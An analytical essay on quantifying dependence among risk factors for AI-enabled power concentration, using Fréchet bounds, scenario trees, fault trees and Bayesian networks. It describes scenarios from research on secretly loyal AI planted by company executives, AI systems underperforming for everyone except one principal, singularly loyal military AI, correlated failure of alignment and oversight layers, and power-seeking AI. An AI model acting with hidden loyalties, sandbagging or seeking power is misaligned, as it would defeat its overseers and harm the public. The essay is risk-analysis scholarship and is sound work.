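# Modeling dependence among AI risk factors with scenario trees, Bayesian networks and copulas

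## Why separate probabilities do not settle the risk of AI-enabled power concentration

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group uses advanced AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be the leadership of an AI company, a head of government with a few allies, or the two working together. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the end point as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Nothing like this has happened before, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they usually break the outcome into events that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each event, and combine the estimates.

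Much of the difficulty lies in combining the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest, a 20% chance that only a few people can use the strongest AI systems, and a 20% chance that outside checks on those people fail. The chance that all three happen would be 0.8% if the events were independent, but it could also be zero or as high as 20%. The three 20% figures are consistent with all of these answers. The answer depends on how much learning about one event changes the probability of another, which is called dependence.

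Several formal methods can represent dependence. A scenario tree is a branching diagram in which each branch has a probability conditional on the path leading to it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, without loops, that builds the overall distribution from local conditional probabilities. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. All three methods rest on the same few ideas from probability theory, and they are worth the effort only if the drivers of the risk depend on one another.

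### Three risk factors that feed one another

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways in which AI would make a coup easier if it surpassed top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The paper comes from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy.

One is singular loyalty. Even dictators currently need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI systems that replace these people could obey a single person. The paper describes a hypothetical military that hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a stand-off with a rival and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

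Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, as a human spy does. The authors think an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to arrange this. Once one generation of internal systems is secretly loyal, the executive can instruct it to make the next generation loyal too, and so on until the military deploys a system descended from it.

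The remaining factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. This can arise between projects, as rising costs, accelerating progress or government centralisation reduce the number of competitors. It can also arise within a project, if security rules keep ordinary staff away from the best systems while senior leaders exempt themselves.

Each risk factor makes the others easier to bring about. A chief executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal can order it to plant secret loyalties in later systems. A head of state with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the military, and whether the systems already there are loyal enough to support a coup. Secretly loyal systems can create exclusive access by helping their principal fully and underperforming for everyone else. Davidson and colleagues conclude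 that these interactions make the risk "even higher than if the risk factors were independent", but they do not estimate how much higher.

80,000 Hours reaches a similar view from a broader list of drivers: power grabs over institutions, economic forces that make some actors enormously rich, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. Controlling a government or a leading company makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information. Wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is less able to resist power grabs or the concentration of wealth. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which driver matters most.

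Besides reinforcing each other directly, risk factors can be dependent because they share a common cause, which raises or lowers the probability of several of them at once. Automated AI research is an example. Davidson and colleagues argue that the first project to automate its research might quickly move far beyond its competitors, because each improvement in the AI speeds up the next. The same automation replaces the human researchers who would otherwise need access to the strongest models, potentially leaving only senior leaders with access. One development could therefore produce both a large lead and narrow access. If automated research speeds up progress only a little, both a runaway lead and the replacement of research staff become less likely.

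Some of the links run against the general pattern. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fairly low probability to routes that involve a company leader, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. On this view, a conspicuous lead might prompt the government to intervene. Davidson and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which one project is so far ahead that no outsider has the technical expertise to audit its systems. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger probably depends on how visible the lead is. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a small group might be able to hide how good its systems are.

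### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A simplified model helps to keep these arguments apart from the arithmetic. The three-factor example is illustrative, with invented numbers, and has these events:

- L: one AI project gains a large lead.
- X: a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems.
- C: outside checks on those people fail.

L, X and C each have a probability of 20%, and AI-enabled power concentration occurs only if all three occur. The probability of all three is an upper bound on the risk, since a group could have every advantage and still not seize power, but the example treats the two as equal to simplify the arithmetic. L corresponds roughly to the concentration between projects that Davidson and colleagues describe, and X to the concentration within projects. The example includes singular and secret loyalties under C, as ways in which soldiers, officials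 and auditors stop being an obstacle.

The 20% attached to each event is its marginal probability, the probability of that event taken by itself, written P(L), P(X) or P(C). The conditional probability P(X | L) is the probability of X given that L has happened. The joint probability P(L and X) is the probability that both happen. One rule connects them, and it holds for any two events whatever:

P(L and X) = P(L) × P(X | L)

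Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(X | L) = P(X). The joint probability equals the product of the marginals only if the events are independent, which for L and X would give 20% × 20% = 4%. If a large lead instead raises the probability of exclusive access to 50%, the joint probability is 20% × 50% = 10%. The marginal probability of X is still 20%, so the other 10 percentage points must fall in the 80% of worlds without a large lead, and the probability of X in those worlds drops to 10% / 80% = 12.5%. A forecaster who raises one conditional probability must therefore lower another or revise the marginal.

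Dependence also runs both ways, whichever event causes the other and even if neither does. In the same illustration, P(L | X) is 50% too, so news of exclusive access would be strong evidence of a large lead.

Engineers met the same problem in fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, review how a fire, a flood or a shared manufacturing history can disable several components together. If one such cause reaches every component whose failure would bring the system down, the system's risk of failure rises or falls to the risk of that cause, and redundant components offer little protection. According to the review, these common-cause failures often dominate random hardware failures in practice.

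With three events the rule extends by one step:

P(L and X and C) = P(L) × P(X | L) × P(C | L and X)

The last term is the probability that checks fail, given both a large lead and exclusive access. If the events are fully independent, so that knowing the outcome of any combination of them doesn't change the probability of the others, every term is 20% and the product is 0.8%.

Checking the events two at a time is not enough to establish this. Suppose every pair among L, X and C is independent, so that each pair has a joint probability of exactly 4%. The probability of all three together can be as high as 4%, which happens if checks fail in every world that has both a lead and exclusive access. It can also be zero. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives a general condition for when the minimum is zero. For three equally likely events, the condition is that two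 of the probabilities add up to no more than 100%, which is true in this example. A forecaster who found no relationship in any pair would therefore still face a range of 0 to 4%, the top of which is five times the probability if all three were independent.

### What the marginals allow

A forecaster who knows the marginals but nothing about dependence can only place the joint probability between two limits, called the Fréchet bounds or Boole–Fréchet bounds. These bounds involve very little mathematics, and George Boole had a version of them in 1854. Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

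Take n events with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and consider first the probability that all of them occur. Any world in which they all occur is a world in which the least likely one occurs, so the joint probability cannot exceed the smallest of the marginals. For the lower limit, look at failures. The i-th event fails to occur with probability 1 − pᵢ. The probability that at least one event fails is no greater than the sum of these, which is n minus the sum of the marginals. Whatever remains is the least probability that nothing fails:

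max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The zero is there because the sum can come out negative and a probability cannot.

The probability that at least one event occurs has limits of the same kind. It must be at least as large as the biggest marginal, and it cannot exceed the sum of the marginals, or 100% if the sum is larger than that:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

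These limits are sharp, meaning that no narrower ones are valid without further information. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) illustrates this with a line of length 1 that represents everything that could happen. Each event is a strip on the line whose length is its probability. The marginals fix the strips' lengths but not their positions. In the three-factor example, the three strips each have length 0.2. If they lie directly on top of one another, all three events coincide over a length of 0.2, so the joint probability is 20%. If they lie end to end, they cover 0.6 of the line without overlapping, so the joint probability is zero. Both arrangements give valid probability distributions with the required marginals.

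Salako also proves formulas for outcomes that need at least k of the n events. These are useful because power concentration may not need all three factors. A group with exclusive access and no outside checks might be able to concentrate power with only a modest lead. The table gives the results for the three-factor example under each rule.

| What the outcome requires | Lowest possible | Independence | Perfect dependence (all three or none) | Highest possible |
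|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of L, X and C | 0% | 0.8% | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of them | 0% | 10.4% | 20% | 30% |
| At least one of them | 20% | 48.8% | 20% | 60% |

The middle row reaches its maximum of 30% when the factors occur only in pairs, with a 10% probability for each of the three possible pairs. Perfect dependence gives a lower probability because all three factors then occur together, when two would be enough.

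For the outcome that needs all three, assuming independence gives a probability very near the bottom of the range, and the top is 25 times higher than that. This is typical of events that are individually unlikely. The lower limit is zero, meaning the outcome might never happen, unless the marginals of the n events add up to more than n − 1. For three events, that requires an average above two thirds.

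Ignoring dependence among the preconditions causes little error when a forecaster is confident of all of them, and more when they are in real doubt. If L, X and C each had a probability of 90%, the joint probability would have to lie between 70% and 90%, and independence would give 72.9%.

Independence is a strong claim about the world, as specific as perfect dependence, and an absence of evidence supports neither. People often defend multiplying the probabilities by saying that independence is the neutral choice when nobody has evidence about the dependence, an idea Ferson and colleagues list among the myths of risk analysis. If the dependence is unknown, the result should be the whole interval of possible joint probabilities. But an interval from 0 to 20% is not much help to anyone deciding how worried to be, and most people who think about AI and power know something about how the factors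 are related.

### A spoken estimate of 10%

The bounds can be applied to an actual forecast. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan asked Tom Davidson, the lead author of the Forethought report, how high the risk of an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson answered 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave roughly the same probability for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves.

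When Filan asked for the reasoning, Davidson described several preconditions as fairly likely: very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, the government could gain a lot of control over it if it tried, there are few effective checks on chief executives, and company leaders will probably want to increase their own influence at the margin. Davidson was less sure about the later steps. An executive might balk at something as egregious as a secret loyalty, or the world might have put checks in place by the time one is possible. The plan might also fail for technical reasons, since the loyalties would have to get into complicated military systems and the plotters would have to trust that their AI was not secretly misaligned. Davidson summarised this as two steps of about 40% each, giving a total of roughly 10%.

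Multiplying the two 40% figures gives 16%. The gap between that and Davidson's estimate is not a serious objection, because Davidson disowned the estimate while giving it. The gap would close if the "fairly likely" preconditions had a combined probability of about 60%, although Davidson did not give one. The meaning of the second 40% matters more.

If the second 40% is a marginal probability, meaning the chance that such a plan would be technically workable whether or not anyone tries it, the Fréchet bounds allow a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 40%. Multiplying the two numbers to get 16% then assumes independence. But if the second 40% is the probability of success given that an executive has gone ahead, multiplying is the correct way to get the joint probability. The answer is 16% however strongly the two steps depend on each other, because the conditional probability already accounts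 for that dependence.

Davidson's phrasing fits the conditional reading better, because asking whether a plan would "actually work out" presupposes a plan. Even so, it is easy to ask oneself a conditional question and answer a marginal one. Leaders do not attempt coups at random. Davidson and colleagues observe that leaders might only contemplate seizing power if they see a clear opportunity. If that is right, attempts occur disproportionately in worlds where they would succeed. Someone who arrived at 40% by considering the technical difficulty in general should therefore go higher for worlds in which an executive has looked at the odds and decided to proceed. However, a reckless or badly informed leader might try when the odds are poor, which would lower the estimate. Which of these probabilities a forecaster gives depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

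Davidson added while answering that 10% might be too low, because a coup could come through the company or through the head of the executive branch, and "maybe you actually just want to add those up". This is a different kind of combination, because either route is enough. If each route had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one would lie between 10% and 20%, and would be 19% if the routes were independent. Adding the two gives 20%, the highest value the marginals allow, which is correct if the routes are mutually exclusive and too high otherwise.

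There is a reasonable case for treating the routes as exclusive. If "the company route" means that a company's leaders end up in control, and "the executive route" means that the head of state does, only one can happen, and their probabilities can be added. They can't be added if each figure is the chance that a route is open, because the same weak oversight and the same powerful AI might open both. Nor can they be added if a president and a chief executive join forces and the forecaster counts that case under both routes. nonplus treats such a partnership as a separate route and ranks it as one of the two largest, along with an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI.

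Across all routes, nonplus gives a probability of about 23% that control over the future falls to a group of fewer than 25 people. Routes involving an AI company leader account for about 8 percentage points of this. The figures mix gut estimates with a simple model. The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. It also concerns the whole world's future, while Davidson's 10% concerned a coup in one country, so it is not a correction of Davidson's figure. Getting an unconditional figure would require multiplying the 23% by the probability that both assumptions hold, then adding the risk from cases where either is false.

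### Dependence raises some risks and lowers others

In the 40% example, positive dependence pushed the answer up. In the 10% example it pushed the answer down. Both follow from one identity:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the separate probabilities of two events are fixed, every percentage point that dependence adds to the probability that both happen is subtracted from the probability that at least one happens. When bad events coincide more often, fewer scenarios contain any of them, but those scenarios are worse on average. Positive dependence therefore raises the risk of an outcome that requires all the events and lowers the risk of an outcome that any one of them can cause. Negative dependence does the reverse.

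Ferson and colleagues give tighter bounds for people who are sure of the sign of the dependence but unsure of its strength. If two events are positively dependent, assuming independence gives the lowest possible probability that both happen and the highest possible probability that at least one does. If each event has a 40% probability, the probability of both is between 16% and 40%. If two routes each have a 10% probability, the probability of at least one is between 10% and 19%.

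Three events can occur together less often than independence would imply, even when each pair is positively dependent. Suppose, however, that exclusive access is at least as likely given a large lead as it is overall, and that failed checks are at least as likely given both a large lead and exclusive access as they are overall. The joint probability in the three-factor example can then no longer fall below 0.8%, though it can still be as high as 20%.

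Real accounts of AI-enabled power concentration contain both structures. They describe several routes, any of which would be enough, and each route has several steps that must all succeed. Positive dependence between steps then raises the overall probability, while positive dependence between routes lowers it. A simple example has two routes with two steps each, and gives every step an illustrative 40% chance of success.

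- If all four steps are independent, each route has a probability of 16%, and the chance of at least one succeeding is 29.4%.
- If the two steps within a route always go together but the routes are independent of each other, the total rises to 64%.
- If the steps within a route are independent but the two routes always succeed or fail together, it falls to 16%.
- If all four steps go together, it is 40%.

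If we know only that the risk factors are correlated, we cannot tell which of these cases applies, or therefore whether the total goes up or down.

Forethought claims that interactions between the risk factors make the risk higher than it would be if the factors were independent. This follows arithmetically when a coup needs several factors together, as in its scenario of a project leader who uses loyal systems and exclusive access to plant secret loyalties throughout the military. But Forethought also holds that exclusive access could be dangerous without wide deployment of loyal AI. Where a single factor is enough, more overlap between the factors would reduce the risk if their separate probabilities stayed the same.

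I think their claim can survive this, because the marginals need not stay fixed.

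## Scenario trees: dependence as a sequence of conditional branches

In the earlier illustration, a large lead raised the probability of exclusive access to 50% while the marginal probability stayed at 20%. That is right if the forecaster's 20% was an average over worlds with and without a large lead. If the forecaster was imagining a world without one, the 20% applies only to such worlds, and the overall probability of exclusive access rises to 26% (20% × 50% + 80% × 20%). The interaction then raises the marginal probability as well as the joint one, so Davidson and colleagues could be right that interactions add to the risk even where a single factor is enough.

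A scenario tree has separate entries for worlds with and without a lead, so anyone who fills it in has to choose between these readings.

### Building the tree

The tree for the three-factor example splits first on whether one project gains a large lead (L). Each branch then splits on exclusive access (X), and each of those on whether outside checks fail (C). This gives eight paths, each ending in a leaf. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path gives the probability of its leaf. This is the chain rule, already given for three events as P(L) × P(X | L) × P(C | L and X).

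In this illustration, L has a probability of 20%. X has a probability of 50% if L happens and 12.5% if it does not. Checks fail with a probability of 60% if both L and X have happened, 30% if exactly one has, and 8/70 (about 11.4%) if neither has.

| Large lead (L) | Exclusive access (X) | Checks fail (C) | Product along the path | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 | 6% |
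| Yes | Yes | No | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 | 4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 | 3% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.70 | 7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.30 | 3% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.70 | 7% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.80 × 0.875 × 8/70 | 8% |
| No | No | No | 0.80 × 0.875 × 62/70 | 62% |

The marginals are unchanged. The leaves with exclusive access add up to 6 + 4 + 3 + 7 = 20%, and the leaves where checks fail add up to 6 + 3 + 3 + 8 = 20%. But the probability that all three factors occur together is now 6%, which is 7.5 times the 0.8% that independence would give. The probability of at least one factor has fallen from 48.8% to 38%.

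The 8/70 is derived from the other probabilities rather than estimated directly. With the 60% and the 30% set, worlds that have a lead, exclusive access or both account for 12 percentage points of failed checks. To keep the marginal at 20%, the other 8 points must come from the 70% of worlds that have neither, which gives 8/70, or about 11.4%. A forecaster who thinks checks are weak even when nobody is ahead will find this too low, and should then raise the marginal or lower one of the other branch probabilities.

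A tree like this can represent any dependence among discrete events, including effects that appear only when three factors coincide, which no list of pairwise relationships can capture. The eight leaf probabilities must add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely, which matches the tree's seven splits. For any joint distribution, dividing joint probabilities gives the conditional probability at each split, and multiplying these along each path recovers the distribution.

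This works only if each probability is conditional on the whole path before it. In the illustrative tree, checks fail in 45% of the worlds with exclusive access, but that figure averages over worlds with and without a large lead. Using it on the top path would ignore the lead and give a 4.5% probability of all three factors instead of 6%, and using the 20% marginal probability that checks fail would give 2%.

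### Event trees and fault trees

The tree above is an event tree, which runs forward from an initiating event through the successes and failures that may follow. In a nuclear plant, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant, and the later branches would show whether each safety system worked and whether the operators responded correctly. A fault tree runs backward from the bad outcome, called the top event, to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the failures it joins must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both methods to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

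As a fault tree, the three-factor example has AI-enabled power concentration at the top and an AND gate leading to L, X and C. Below C there might be another AND gate, if auditors, courts and the armed forces would all have to fail. This layout helps identify the combinations that matter, but it is easier to misuse for arithmetic because a gate has no obvious place for a conditional probability. An analyst who multiplies the three marginals at the AND gate gets 0.8%.

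Analysts often combine fault trees with event trees, using a fault tree to calculate the probability of a branch in the event tree. The same component, such as an electricity supply, can appear in the fault trees for several branches, which makes those branches dependent.

Both methods need a list of the ways things can go wrong. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a list for general-purpose AI systems, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. The list is at least as hard to write for a political outcome with no precedent. If nobody thought of a particular route to power, the tree has no branch for it and in effect gives it a probability of zero.

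### The beta-factor model

Common-cause failures are too rare for nuclear engineers to count reliably at any one plant. The beta-factor model handles them with a single extra number. It splits each component's failure probability, Q, into two portions. A fraction β comes from shared causes that disable every redundant component together, and the remainder comes from faults in one component alone. If a system has n identical components and fails only when all of them do, then approximately

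P(all fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Suppose two backup pumps each have an illustrative 1% chance of failing when needed, and β, the share of those failures due to a shared cause, is 10%. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail 0.01% of the time. The model gives 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.108%, which is nearly eleven times as high. Adding a third pump would lower the independent figure to 0.0001%, but the model's figure would only fall to about 0.1%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth pump would barely reduce it.

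Engineers can estimate β from failure records pooled across many plants. No such records exist for the drivers of AI-enabled power concentration, so any β would be a guess. The model's single parameter also cannot match all the joint probabilities in the three-factor example, because the shared cause disables either every component or none. A β of about 28% reproduces the 6% joint probability of all three factors, but it gives every pair a joint probability of about 7.8%, while the tree has 10% for L and X and 9% for each of the other pairs. The alpha-factor model, which is common in nuclear risk assessment, has separate parameters for failures that affect two, three or more components.

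### Do layers of protection fail together?

The same problem arises in AI safety, where developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections that are each meant to be enough if the others fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of them then add no protection.

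Under the beta-factor formula, even a little correlation makes the failure estimate that assumes independence much too low. With β at 10%, the ten techniques all fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique they were meant to improve on.

Dung and Mai then examine seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems that pretend to be aligned. They find that three inexpensive techniques share nearly all their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three fit into the same standard training process and depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have largely different weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge.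 Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

A less reliable technique can therefore be the better addition. Suppose an existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first fails too, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% risk. These numbers are illustrative, because Dung and Mai's table shows whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition but not how likely that condition is. They call their analysis exploratory, and it makes dependence between the layers plausible but doesn't provide probabilities for the tree's branches.

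A sharper dispute concerns *AI Survival Stories* (2025), whose model already uses the right formula. The paper, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, the systems turn out to be aligned, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the model multiplies the probability that each fails given that the previous ones have. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%.

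Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but lowers its last probability, the chance that oversight succeeds, from 50% to 25%. The most promising way to oversee a powerful AI system is probably with other AI systems, which works only if those are aligned. If alignment has already failed, half the methods of oversight might be unavailable. This change raises the risk of catastrophe to 9.4%. If a research ban is also treated as a form of oversight that is no longer available by that stage, the risk rises to 10.4%.

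Grossi's figures are not quite consistent. If aligned AI always makes oversight work, as Grossi assumes, and alignment has a 50% chance, then oversight works in the 50% of cases where alignment succeeds. That already accounts for Grossi's entire 50% chance that oversight works, so oversight would always fail when alignment fails, and the risk of catastrophe would be 12.5%. But if the original 50% was already a considered judgment about cases where alignment has failed, 6.25% needs no correction. The objection is a good reason to doubt that people have made that judgment when they write down 50%, but it does not establish a better number.

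Outside checks on a small group seeking power, such as courts, auditors, ministries and armed forces, are also layers of defense. If they all come to rely on AI systems from one developer, a hidden loyalty in those systems could disable these seemingly separate checks together.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain of conditional probabilities about AI. It concerns AI systems that take power for themselves, not people who use AI to take it. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. Each premise in the chain covers the period up to 2070 and has a probability conditional on all the earlier ones.

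| Premise | Probability, given all earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
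| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and other forecasters have since assigned their own probabilities to the same premises.

The fifth probability is hard to estimate because it is conditional on the earlier premises, unlike the overall chance that AI disempowers humanity or the chance that it could. A forecaster has to imagine a world where these systems exist, companies badly want them, safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world has probably had warnings and failed to act on them, which is evidence about how it would handle the next stage. Carlsmith warns that people may not update fully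 on the earlier premises and so may treat them as less correlated than they are. When each premise makes the next more likely, that mistake makes the final answer too low.

A shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix allows a rough check. It omits the premise about incentives and gives the third premise a probability of 35% instead of 40%. Since strong incentives have a probability of 80%, these figures imply that the third premise would have only a 15% chance without them (80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%). This substantial dependence fits Carlsmith's explanation that unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive if nobody has much reason to build them. The shorter chain has one fewer requirement, so its total should be at least as high as the full chain's 5.1%, but it is 4.6%. A gap this small means little because Carlsmith describes the numbers as unstable.

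Dropping the conditions would matter far more. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional claims and notes the change, which is harmless in a philosophical discussion of whether the premises are true. But if someone attached Carlsmith's six percentages to the unconditional versions, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 40% under the Fréchet bounds, and multiplying the percentages would assume independence.

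Carlsmith's chain is one path through a tree, and it needs only six numbers because it ignores every other path. It therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, as Carlsmith acknowledges. An AI system could also seek power after someone built it out of curiosity, without strong incentives. *Eli's review of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* suggests that the framing may bias readers toward low estimates, because it treats catastrophe as something that needs many steps rather than safety as something humanity has to achieve. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics, agree that their four-layer model of survival gives an upper bound, because humanity might survive in some way that is not on their list, but they doubt the overestimate is large.

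### Large trees and chain event graphs

A full tree avoids these one-sided bounds if its branches cover every possibility, but it soon becomes too large to fill in. A full tree for Carlsmith's six premises would have 64 leaves. One for ten yes-or-no factors would have 1,024 leaves and require 1,023 separate probability estimates, most of them for combinations that nobody has considered.

Continuous quantities make this worse. A lead might last three weeks or five years, and it has to be divided into bins to fit in the tree. Five bins for each of three factors produce 125 leaves. Wide bins reduce the number of leaves but discard information, often where it matters most. If "large lead" means anything over a year, leads of thirteen months and five years get the same branch probabilities.

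If the answers are consistent, the order of the branches doesn't affect the joint probability, but it does affect how hard the questions are. When the three-factor example is reversed, the probabilities along the path to all three factors are 20% for failed checks, 45% for exclusive access given failed checks, and 66.7% for a large lead given both, and their product is still 6%. But estimating the last probability requires reasoning from effects back to a likely cause, which most people find awkward. Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, recommend following the order in which experts naturally tell the story.

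Their example is applying for food assistance in the United States. A household decides whether to apply, learns whether it was approved, and then tries to use its benefits card. With an ordinary table of conditional probabilities, analysts must specify the probability that an application succeeds given that the household never applied. They don't need that probability in a tree, because the path ends if the household doesn't apply.

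Wilkerson and Smith also describe chain event graphs, which shrink a tree by merging points that have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities. In the three-factor example, checks fail with a probability of 30% after a large lead without exclusive access, and also after exclusive access without a large lead. Merging those two points reduces the number of probabilities needed from seven to six. The reduction grows quickly with the size of the tree. If the probabilities at each stage of a ten-factor tree depended only on how many factors had already occurred, the tree would need 55 probabilities instead of 1,023.

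Merging these two points assumes that either advantage, on its own, would affect outside checks in the same way. That is a strong assumption if, for example, one advantage is a company's large lead over its rivals and the other is a head of state's private access to the best model. An analyst who merges the points because two rounded guesses happened to match makes this assumption unintentionally.

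Merging branches also does not show why the probabilities have the values they do. The tree in the three-factor example would look the same whether a large lead leads to exclusive access or automated AI research makes both more likely. If a forecaster who believed in the common cause learned that automated research was progressing slowly, they would have to revise the branches one by one, and the diagram would not show which ones to change. Adding automated research as a first split would fix this but would double the size of the tree. A Bayesian network can instead include the cause as a single variable with arrows to the factors it affects.

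## Bayesian networks: dependence through shared causes

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second. Each node has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single row, its marginal probability. The arrows cannot form a loop. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the joint probability:

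P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A Bayesian network uses the chain rule with some of the conditions dropped. Each node's probability is conditional only on the node's parents, rather than on the whole path before it as in a scenario tree.

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) point out in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* that the information in the diagram lies in the missing arrows. An arrow only allows for dependence, since the rows of its table might be identical. A missing arrow asserts that there is no direct link. Once we know the states of a node's parents, learning about any other variable that isn't downstream of the node doesn't change the node's probabilities.

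### One common cause in the three-factor example

Suppose the three factors in the illustrative example share a cause, the rapid automation of AI research (F). F has a probability of 25%. A large lead (L), exclusive access (X) and the failure of outside checks (C) each have a probability of 50% if F happens and 10% if it does not. The network has an arrow from F to each factor and none between the factors.

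The marginals are still 20%, since 25% × 50% + 75% × 10% = 20%. To find the probability that all three occur, we calculate it separately for worlds with and without F and add the results:

P(L and X and C) = 0.25 × 0.5³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ = 3.125% + 0.075% = 3.2%

This is four times the 0.8% that independence would give, even though no factor affects another. Nearly 98% of the risk comes from the quarter of worlds in which research is rapidly automated. The probability of at least one factor occurring falls from 48.8% under independence to 42.2%.

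The scenario tree in the previous section had the same marginals but gave a 6% probability that all three factors occur together. A large lead raised the probability of exclusive access to 50% in that tree, but only to 35% in this network. Someone who thinks 35% is too low could strengthen F's influence or add an arrow from L to X.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that outsiders could not audit a project that was far enough ahead. If so, a lead makes checks more likely to fail even when we already know how fast automation is going, and the network is missing an arrow from L to C.

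Sometimes the problem is a missing variable. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes building a network of about 30 nodes with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. The expert first drew arrows from records of winter cold to cold stress in the orchard and to regional reports of cold stress. The expert then realised that the reports and the orchard's condition would still be related if the weather records were known, because both depended on whether the region had really suffered cold stress, which the diagram omitted. Adding that variable solved the problem. If forecasters think L and X are still related after accounting for F, they could likewise look for another shared cause, such as a government centralising AI development.

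The apple-tree expert could draw on ten years of cases. For AI risks, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the graph itself is a strong assumption and is difficult to validate fully.

### Updating on evidence

A network shows what news about one factor implies for the rest. Suppose forecasters learn that one project has gained a large lead. By Bayes' rule, the probability of F becomes

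P(F | L) = P(F) × P(L | F) / P(L) = 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 62.5%

The probability of exclusive access is then 62.5% × 50% + 37.5% × 10% = 35%. The lead is evidence of rapid automation, which makes exclusive access more likely, but the lead does not itself cause exclusive access.

| What forecasters learn | F | X | C | All three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 20% | 20% | 3.2% |
| A large lead | 62.5% | 35% | 35% | 16% |
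| A large lead and exclusive access | 89.3% | 100% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| No large lead | 15.6% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Rapid automation (F) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| No rapid automation | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

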